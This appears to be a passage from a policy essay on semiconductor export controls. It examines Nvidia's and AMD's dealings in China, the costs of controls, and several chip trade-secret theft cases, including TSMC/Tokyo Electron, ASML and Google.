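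### Nvidia's statement about Shanghai

Nvidia's conduct in 2025 appears to support the critics. In May, after the Financial Times reported on the planned research centre in Shanghai, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company was not sending China any GPU designs "to be modified to comply with export controls", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego. GPUs are the graphics processors from which Nvidia developed its AI chips.

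CNBC summarised this as a promise not to send GPU plans to China, but the wording only rules out sending designs to be altered so that they fall below the American limits. TrendForce, summarising the same Financial Times report, says the Shanghai team would take part in chip design verification and product optimisation for Nvidia's global research. Engineers who verify a chip normally need some of its code or specifications, though the chip might be one that China may lawfully receive.

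The statement is also weak evidence of what Nvidia would do if no law applied, because technology for chips like the H100 had needed a licence for China since 2022. TrendForce gives legal risk as the reason for keeping core design abroad. Nvidia probably would have refused to hand over its best designs anyway, because it makes far more from selling chips than a Chinese company would likely pay for the designs.

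In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, remained concerned about the security of Nvidia's technology. They pointed out that the company's most important property exists as knowledge and digital files, which could be transferred without leaving physical evidence. They also worried that Nvidia could train future competitors. Former Nvidia employees based in China had founded Biren, a designer of AI processors that BIS later put on the Entity List. The senators asked Nvidia how it would respond if officials demanded its technology in return for access to the Chinese market.

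The day after the letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed that the Shanghai research would continue, according to Nextgov's *NVIDIA to keep Shanghai operations despite lawmaker concerns* (2025). TrendForce reports that Nvidia wanted to attract Chinese AI talent, which is a good commercial reason to keep the research there. The company gains from these engineers' work while they stay, but if some of them leave and improve Chinese military computing, much of the harm falls on others. So a company can guard its files carefully and still choose to take this risk.

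### AMD's joint venture

AMD, which competes with Intel in processors and with Nvidia in AI chips, chose in 2016 to share chip designs with a Chinese joint venture. Its annual report for that year, the *10-K* (2017), says the venture was formed in February with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment, or THATIC. *China Calling* (Smith, 2016) described THATIC as an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD would supply designs for x86 processors, the kind used in most servers, as well as other chip designs and considerable engineering help.

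The venture consisted of two companies. AMD held a majority of one (51 percent, according to WikiChip's *THATIC*) and a minority of the other. It contributed patents in exchange for its shares, and the Chinese partner provided the financing. For the licence, AMD would receive about $293 million over several years as the venture reached milestones, plus royalties on the chips. AMD also agreed to provide technical support while the chips were being developed. The deal thus combined a joint venture with a licence that included teaching, two of the methods the 1976 task force considered most effective for transferring know-how.

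AMD needed the money. It had an operating loss of $372 million in 2016, on revenue of $4.3 billion, and would have lost $460 million without the $88 million it had already booked from the licence. The company described the deal as part of its "IP monetization strategy" and said the venture's main purpose was to help it expand in the Chinese server market. These motives closely match those the task force had found forty years earlier. AMD's shares rose 23 percent after hours on the day it announced the deal, according to Fortune's *AMD Revenue Hit by Weak Demand in China* (2016), though it also reported better revenue than analysts expected.

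The same annual report warned that AMD could lose a competitive advantage if it failed to protect its technology adequately. AMD wanted to stop people from taking its designs without paying, but it was willing to license some of them for a fee.

Some of the risk fell on Intel, which dominated the server market, while AMD had few server sales to lose. PC Perspective's *AMD Licenses Server Processor Technology to Chinese Companies* (2016) noted that the deal could create competitors for both AMD and Intel, and that Intel did not license x86 designs at all. This was the situation the task force had described, in which the market leader keeps its designs and a weaker competitor sells similar ones.

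Burt (2018) reports in *Chinese Company Building x86 Chips Under Joint Venture With AMD* that by July 2018 the partner's company, Hygon, was producing server chips modelled on AMD's Epyc design. BIS put Hygon and both joint venture companies on the Entity List in June 2019. The listing restricted further help, but the designs had already been in China for some time. AMD responded to criticism that year by saying that it had briefed American agencies before the deal, that none had objected, and that the licence covered only one generation of technology.

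If AMD's account is right, the deal shows that a company will sell a valuable design if it needs the money and nobody stops it, not that it will defy its government. The deal also suggests that officials may be slow to see the danger, in which case licensing may not work well. One joint venture can't show how often companies would make such deals. But it counts against the strong form of the critics' argument, that self-interest makes compulsion unnecessary, because that argument requires companies to refuse consistently.

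### What controls cost

Critics can concede all this and still argue that controls do more harm than good. They say controls drive customers to foreign competitors, make hiring harder and reduce the revenue that pays for research.

The worry that export controls drive customers away dates back to at least the 1980s. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 review, accepted that the West should make it harder for the Soviet Union to acquire military technology but called for more attention to the health of American industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the review found that foreign buyers were looking for other sources, partly because they saw the United States as an unreliable supplier. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, James Lewis, a former negotiator of the Wassenaar Arrangement, writes that after Washington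 restricted satellites and their components, European companies developed replacements and American suppliers permanently lost part of the market. The Semiconductor Industry Association wants no controls on items that foreign companies can also supply, except the most dangerous munitions.

Controls slow hiring because companies have to check what foreign engineers may see. The burden is probably heaviest at small companies. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the 1987 review, reported that the regulations filled more than 570 pages and that smaller exporters had less business over which to spread compliance costs.

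The argument about research money is the most specific to chips. American semiconductor companies spend an average of 18.75 percent of their revenue on research and development, compared with roughly 3 percent across industry, according to Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a 2025 article in a New York University law journal. If that share held, a company that lost $1 billion in sales would cut its research by almost $190 million. In *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that lost sales would also help Chinese companies, which would gain customers, spread their costs over more chips and charge less.

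Estimates of the total loss differ so much that they provide little guidance. Steinfeld cites one projection of $1 trillion if American chip companies lost the entire Chinese market, and another of about $83 billion. He also acknowledges that total American chip sales to China had recently continued to rise despite the controls. The damage so far has been uneven. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 because of restrictions on its H20 chip.

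### What defenders answer

Supporters of controls reply that China would try to replace American suppliers anyway. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, argues that Beijing's policy of technological self-reliance predates American chip controls. It does, but controls can still speed up the move to self-reliance. They give Chinese buyers a reason to accept a worse domestic product, which gives domestic suppliers the sales and experience they lack.

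Evidence also suggests that controls cause delay. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War controls and their lessons for China, cites reports of equipment shortages at Chinese chipmakers that caused bottlenecks and limited yields of usable chips. The Soviet record was similar. The 1987 review cited intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for technology they obtained illegally, and Soviet documents suggesting that they met only about a third of their requirements each year. But 70 percent of the Western items they targeted and obtained were under some form of control, so the controls often failed to stop them. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also argues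 that the aim should be to slow China, not to stop it.

Critics can't argue both that a company would never sell its best designs and that a rule against selling them costs it a lot of revenue. If the company would have kept the designs anyway, the rule costs it almost no revenue. Nvidia's H20 losses came from chips it wanted to sell, and there is no sign that it has lost anything comparable because it can't export its layouts.

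Export controls still burden a company that never intended to sell its secrets, because it has to classify files and apply for permission to share them with its own staff abroad. Arm, ASML and the design software vendors also earn much of their income by supplying designs, machines or tools, so a control on knowledge can reduce their sales. Arm's modest losses on its fastest cores suggest that a narrow control can have little effect on income, but the losses might be larger if the control covered most of what Arm licenses.

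Many supporters of the cost argument object to controls on products. Lewis thinks that restrictions on American chips have accelerated China's efforts to make its own, but that allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment have set China back by years. He would export chips and withhold the technology for producing them. The proposals in ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* are also mostly about chips. They include a ban on sales to organisations that threaten national security and a waiting period of 6 or 12 months before Chinese companies could order new chips.

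The 1976 task force had reached much the same position as Lewis. It wanted to lift controls on most products and concentrate them on design and manufacturing know-how, because a country that receives know-how can keep building on it. The 1987 reviewers also found the controls too broad. They estimated that up to half of the non-military manufactured goods the United States exported in 1985 had needed some form of licence. They noted that a Pentagon study that had tried to measure the benefits of controls relied on 79 important cases out of 2,000 applications for its conclusions. They inferred that most of the benefits probably came from a narrow range of technology.

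### The form that survives

The critics have a strong argument about theft from large companies. Nvidia and TSMC would lose so much from a serious leak that they have reason to pay for most of the security a government would want. A detailed government rule on how they store their files might add little, unless actual thefts show that their security is worse than their incentives suggest. The case for compulsion is stronger for small suppliers, which can hold a valuable part of another company's secret but have little of their own to lose.

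Companies' self-interest is a poor argument against requiring licences for the sale of their secrets. A company will usually refuse to sell a secret that is worth more to it than the buyer will pay, but this protects the public only while offers stay low and the company stays financially healthy. In 2016 Intel had reason to keep its server designs, while AMD had reason to sell its own. A licence requirement for such unpublished designs would have burdened Intel very little, and would have made the government decide whether AMD's deal was worth the risk.

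## Thefts and leaks of chip secrets

Between 2023 and 2025, TSMC engineers let a former colleague copy details of the company's newest processes, even though few companies would lose more from a leak. Companies have good reason to prevent theft, so actual thefts show how much protection self-interest provides.

### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Tokyo Electron is Japan's largest maker of chipmaking machines and a major supplier to TSMC. Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had worked on yield at TSMC, left to join the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. He wanted TSMC to choose Tokyo Electron's machines for more of the etching steps in its 2-nanometre process, and he asked former colleagues for information that would help.

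In August 2023, Chen Li-ming met an engineer, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop and let Chen photograph the screen, according to the court's summary of the facts as reported by Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, did much the same at home. The material included data on the performance of etching machines, which Tokyo Electron could use to evaluate and improve its own machines.

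A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, began sending Chen Li-ming pictures of files in May 2024, using a password borrowed from an unsuspecting colleague. The files concerned the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, which comes after the 2-nanometre one. Some news reports call it a 14-nanometre process, probably because the legal category covers processes of 14 nanometres and below.

TSMC noticed "abnormal access" to confidential files and filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). TSMC has not publicly explained how it found the leak. In *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, the legal scholar 章 (2026) draws on Taiwanese press reports to describe a system that limits files to staff who need them, records who opens which files, and alerts security staff to unusual patterns. A detention order from the 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026), the Intellectual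 Property and Commercial Court that tried the case, cites TSMC's account and monitoring records among the grounds for suspecting Chen Wei-chieh.

Prosecutors discovered Chen Wei-chieh's leak while investigating the 2-nanometre leak. They found more TSMC files in the Tokyo Electron subsidiary's cloud storage, according to Hsieh and Wu (2026), in *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft*. Chen Li-ming then identified Chen Wei-chieh as his source. By then, Chen Wei-chieh had replaced his phone and work computer.

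On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison for five offences, Chen Wei-chieh to six years, Wu to three and Ko to two. Prosecutors had asked for nine years for Wu and seven for Ko, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Wu and Ko had both confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness. Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying and sending the files but denied breaking the National Security Act. Lu Yi-yin, who worked for the Tokyo Electron subsidiary, received a suspended 10-month sentence for deleting Chen Li-ming's photographs.

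The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), in the first conviction of a company under the act's rules on core technologies. It suspended the fine for three years on condition that the subsidiary pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million.

The subsidiary told Reuters on 21 May that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling in*). Wu, Ko and the prosecutors didn't appeal either (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of the other two engineers, which made their sentences final. Lu's appeal was still pending that day (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*).

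Taiwan had tightened its laws mainly because it feared Chinese theft, but the recipient in this case was a supplier from a friendly country. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) asked whether the leak was connected to Japan's efforts to build up its own chip industry. But the judge said that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", Newsday reported. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company organised the theft.

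TSMC told the court that the secrets had not gone beyond the subsidiary and its Japanese parent, Tokyo Electron. That limited the damage, but Tokyo Electron also sells machines to TSMC's competitors. If its engineers had used TSMC's data to improve a machine, those competitors could have benefited without seeing the data themselves.

### Other thefts by employees

In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 documents for use in China. They allege that he planned to start a semiconductor materials analysis company there with a recruiter working for Chinese military intelligence, and to staff it with Taiwanese engineers. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports that TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered the copies before any technology left. If the charges are right, TSMC's monitoring prevented a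 transfer, unlike in the Tokyo Electron case, where it stopped one that had already begun.

ASML's trade secrets have been stolen several times. In 2014, former employees of its software business in California founded XTAL, which used ASML's source code to develop competing mask-correction software. ASML sued in 2016 and won a jury verdict. A court awarded it $845 million in 2019, but XTAL had already gone bankrupt. ASML later warned investors that Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company associated with XTAL, was selling products in China that might infringe its rights.

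In February 2023, ASML disclosed in its annual report that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The company didn't consider the theft material to its business, but said the employee might have broken export control rules and that it had told the authorities. The Dutch newspaper NRC later reported that the employee had gone to work for Huawei. In July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for sending chip manufacturing information to Russia in breach of European sanctions. He had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP.

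In May 2022, Google engineer Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen living in California, began copying files to a personal account while building ties with Chinese technology companies. The files contained information about the AI processors Google designs and the systems that run them. When Google noticed a new upload in December 2023, Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, according to the indictment. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, then searched its records and found the earlier uploads. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

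### Intrusions from outside

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, stole employees' login details and some of the company's source code, and began publishing them online. Nvidia discovered the intrusion that month. The group wanted money and changes to Nvidia's products, and showed no sign of wanting to build chips. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part.

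According to NRC, hackers linked to China had access to NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020 and were looking for chip designs. The intrusion was discovered after the same group entered the network of the Dutch airline Transavia, where investigators found traces leading to NXP. NXP said the theft had caused no material damage because the data were too complex for anyone to copy its designs easily. That may be true, but admitting damage would have embarrassed the company, and a competitor can learn from a design without reproducing it.

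### The cases side by side

The last column of the table is an assessment of whether requiring a licence to export the technology would have made the loss less likely or less harmful.

| Case | What was taken | Who detected it | Time to detection | Law used | Would a licence rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2-nanometre files | Photographs of process and etching data | TSMC | Nearly two years | Taiwan's National Security Act and trade-secret law | No |
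| TSMC, 1.4-nanometre files | Pictures of process files | Prosecutors | At least a year | National Security Act | No |
| TSMC deputy manager (alleged) | Copies of 21 documents | TSMC | Not reported | National Security Act and trade-secret law (charges) | No |
| ASML and XTAL | Source code for mask correction | ASML | Up to two years | US trade-secret law | No |
| ASML employee in China | Technical data | ASML | Not disclosed | No prosecution announced | Possibly, by limiting access |
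| Former ASML and NXP engineer | Manufacturing information sent to Russia | Unclear | Unclear | EU sanctions | No; the transfer was already illegal |
| Google | Files on AI chips and systems | Google | About 19 months | US espionage and trade-secret law | Possibly, by limiting access |
| Nvidia | Source code and login details | Nvidia | Probably about a week | British criminal law | No |
| NXP | Chip designs, according to NRC | Investigators at another company | More than two years | No prosecution known | No |
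| Chinese lithography prototype | Mostly engineers' experience | Reuters reported it | Not applicable | No prosecution known | Yes for parts, less for experience |

Most of the thieves were employees with legitimate access to the company's systems, or people those employees helped, and locks and passwords do little to stop them. The companies discovered the thefts mainly through records of staff activity, usually after the thief had been copying files for a year or more. The exception was Nvidia, whose intruders announced themselves.

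### Thefts nobody finds

This list includes only thefts that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often companies lose secrets. It probably also understates how long thefts last, since the longest-running ones may still be going on.

Even the known cases were discovered partly by luck. NXP might not have found its intruders if they had not also attacked the airline. Without the investigation of the first Tokyo Electron leak, prosecutors would have had no reason to search the cloud storage that held the 1.4-nanometre files, and the second, more sensitive leak might have gone undetected.

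Some detected thefts also stay out of the news. In one criminal case, according to an order from Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, TSMC asked the court to keep records on protective coatings, cleaning solutions and factory quality confidential. Other companies may settle quietly or dismiss the employee without going to court. Newspapers also report losses more readily than attempts that a company's security stopped, which creates a bias in the other direction.

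### What the files leave out

A thief who gets the right file may still lack the skill to use it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found that no team succeeded from written descriptions alone, and that every successful team had contact with people who had already built the laser.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some recently retired, who worked under false names inside the secure site. China offered recruits signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, roughly $420,000 to $700,000. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for a working chip by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more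 realistic.

The engineers knew how the machine worked, but they couldn't make all of its parts. Reuters reported that the team used components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, and that it struggled to match the optics that Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML built its first prototype around 2001 and took nearly two decades to get from there to commercial chips. China could be much faster because it knows the approach works and has experienced people, but it still needs suppliers who can make mirrors and other parts to extraordinary precision.

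The report used unnamed sources to describe a secret programme, so outsiders can't easily check its details. It also doesn't show that the engineers took any files. Someone who spent fifteen years working on ASML's light sources could contribute a great deal from memory.

SMIC's history also suggests that people can matter more than documents. TSMC twice accused SMIC of taking its trade secrets, and SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005 and for cash and shares in 2009, but it remained several years behind TSMC. In 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, as co-chief executive, and two years later it began making 14-nanometre chips. In a 2020 letter, Liang wrote that his team had developed everything from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, though he was threatening to resign at the time and had reason to stress his contribution. SMIC also had foreign machines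 and generous state support, but it moved faster after Liang arrived.

TSMC had tried to restrict where Liang worked. When he left in 2009, he accepted a two-year ban on joining competitors and received shares worth NT$46 million for observing it, according to 章. He then moved to Samsung. TSMC persuaded a court to bar him from working there until the end of 2015, on the grounds that he could hardly avoid using what he knew. 章 calls this the only such ruling in Taiwan so far. The ruling restricted him for only a few years, and by 2017 he was free to work for SMIC.

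The same problem has come up again with Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC senior vice-president who joined Intel in October 2025. TSMC sued him the following month, and prosecutors were still investigating in April 2026. According to press reports, he took dozens of boxes of notes, which may have been theft, but his experience would be valuable to Intel even without them.

Stolen files are most useful to a company that already has good engineers, similar machines and a working factory. Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, for example, needed only certain measurements to improve equipment it already made. XTAL's founders also understood the code because they had worked on it or beside people who had.

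### Licences, security rules and prison

A licence requirement would not have stopped most of these thefts, because people who steal secrets don't apply for licences. The Russian engineer made his transfer even though it was already illegal. The sanctions did make it easier to punish him, because prosecutors didn't have to rely on trade-secret law alone.

Licensing can, however, limit who has access to secrets. If ASML needs a licence to put certain drawings on a server its Chinese staff can read, and doesn't get one, an employee in China has less to steal. A stricter American rule on deemed exports could have had a similar effect at Google, depending on Ding's immigration status and the chips he worked on. BIS currently exempts most AI chip technology from that rule. Ending the exemption would deny some thieves access, but it would also exclude many honest engineers and would not affect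 Taiwanese citizens working in Taiwan.

Export controls on machines can also make a stolen design harder to use. In October 2018 BIS put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, while American prosecutors were preparing to charge it with conspiring to steal secrets from its American rival Micron. Jinhua's American equipment suppliers withdrew, and its plans for mass production stalled. The listing did far more to stop the company than the prosecution, which ended in 2024 when a judge acquitted it. But the government had therefore imposed a severe penalty for a theft it later failed to prove.

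Compulsory security standards would probably help companies that lack basic protection the most. The intruders spent two years inside NXP, which suggests that stricter rules and outside inspections might have helped there. TSMC is a harder case, because it already restricted access and recorded what its staff did. A rule could have required it to respond to warning signs sooner, but regulators would have needed to know which signs mattered.

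Taiwan's law also puts pressure on the company that receives the secrets. Prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary for failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. According to 章, they found that it had general rules and warnings but no concrete preventive measures. A company that hires a competitor's or customer's engineer may benefit from not asking where useful information came from, and TSMC can't control that. The fine was small compared with Tokyo Electron's annual revenue of around $16 billion, which is more than 3,000 times as much. The conviction may have hurt the company more by damaging its reputation, and 章 reports that the subsidiary replaced its chairman and president.

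A 10-year prison sentence is exceptionally harsh by Taiwanese standards. Statistics published by the law firm TIPLO show that the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced 1,062 defendants in criminal appeals from 2016 to 2025. Only four received more than five years, while 596 received six months or less. These figures cover all intellectual property crimes, including minor ones such as selling counterfeit goods, so they are a poor guide to how courts treat serious industrial theft.

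Civil damages can also be modest. In May 2026 the same court, the 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026), ordered a man to destroy data belonging to the American equipment maker Lam Research and pay the company and its Taiwanese unit NT$3.3 million, or about US$100,000. It rejected their other claims. The disputed documents included drawings of parts for deposition and etching machines, according to an order from the 智慧財產及商業法院.

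It is too early to tell whether the long sentences will deter others. Taiwan's heavier penalties for stealing core technologies took effect in December 2023, four months after Wu opened his laptop for Chen Li-ming. When Ko and Chen Wei-chieh helped Chen Li-ming after that date, no court had yet convicted anyone under the new rules. Engineers now know that the courts will apply them.

A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin suggests that, for other crimes, the likelihood of arrest deters people more than the length of the sentence. The same seems plausible for the theft of chip secrets. Chen Li-ming risked years in prison to do better at his job, which makes little sense unless he thought TSMC would not find out. Better monitoring may therefore prevent more thefts than longer sentences would.

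The threat of prison is least likely to deter people who can leave for China, where Taiwan has little chance of arresting them. 章 doubts that Taiwan could enforce its law in the United States either.

Companies have less incentive to report a theft than to prevent one. Reporting may worry customers and bring investigators into the business, while much of the benefit goes to other possible victims. NXP and ASML both considered their losses immaterial, but they were judging the effect on their business rather than on national security. Taiwanese prosecutors did not prosecute a fourth TSMC employee who had shown information to Chen Li-ming, because there was no sign that he meant it for use abroad and TSMC filed no complaint against him. They can pursue thefts of core technologies without a complaint, but 章 notes that they would struggle without the company's cooperation.

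Requiring companies to report serious thefts confidentially to the government would address this problem at less cost than detailed rules on storage. Officials could warn other companies and look for the same intruders elsewhere, much as the airline's investigators did by accident for NXP. Companies might look less hard for thefts if each discovery led to an official investigation, so the requirement would work best if prompt reporting protected them from penalties.
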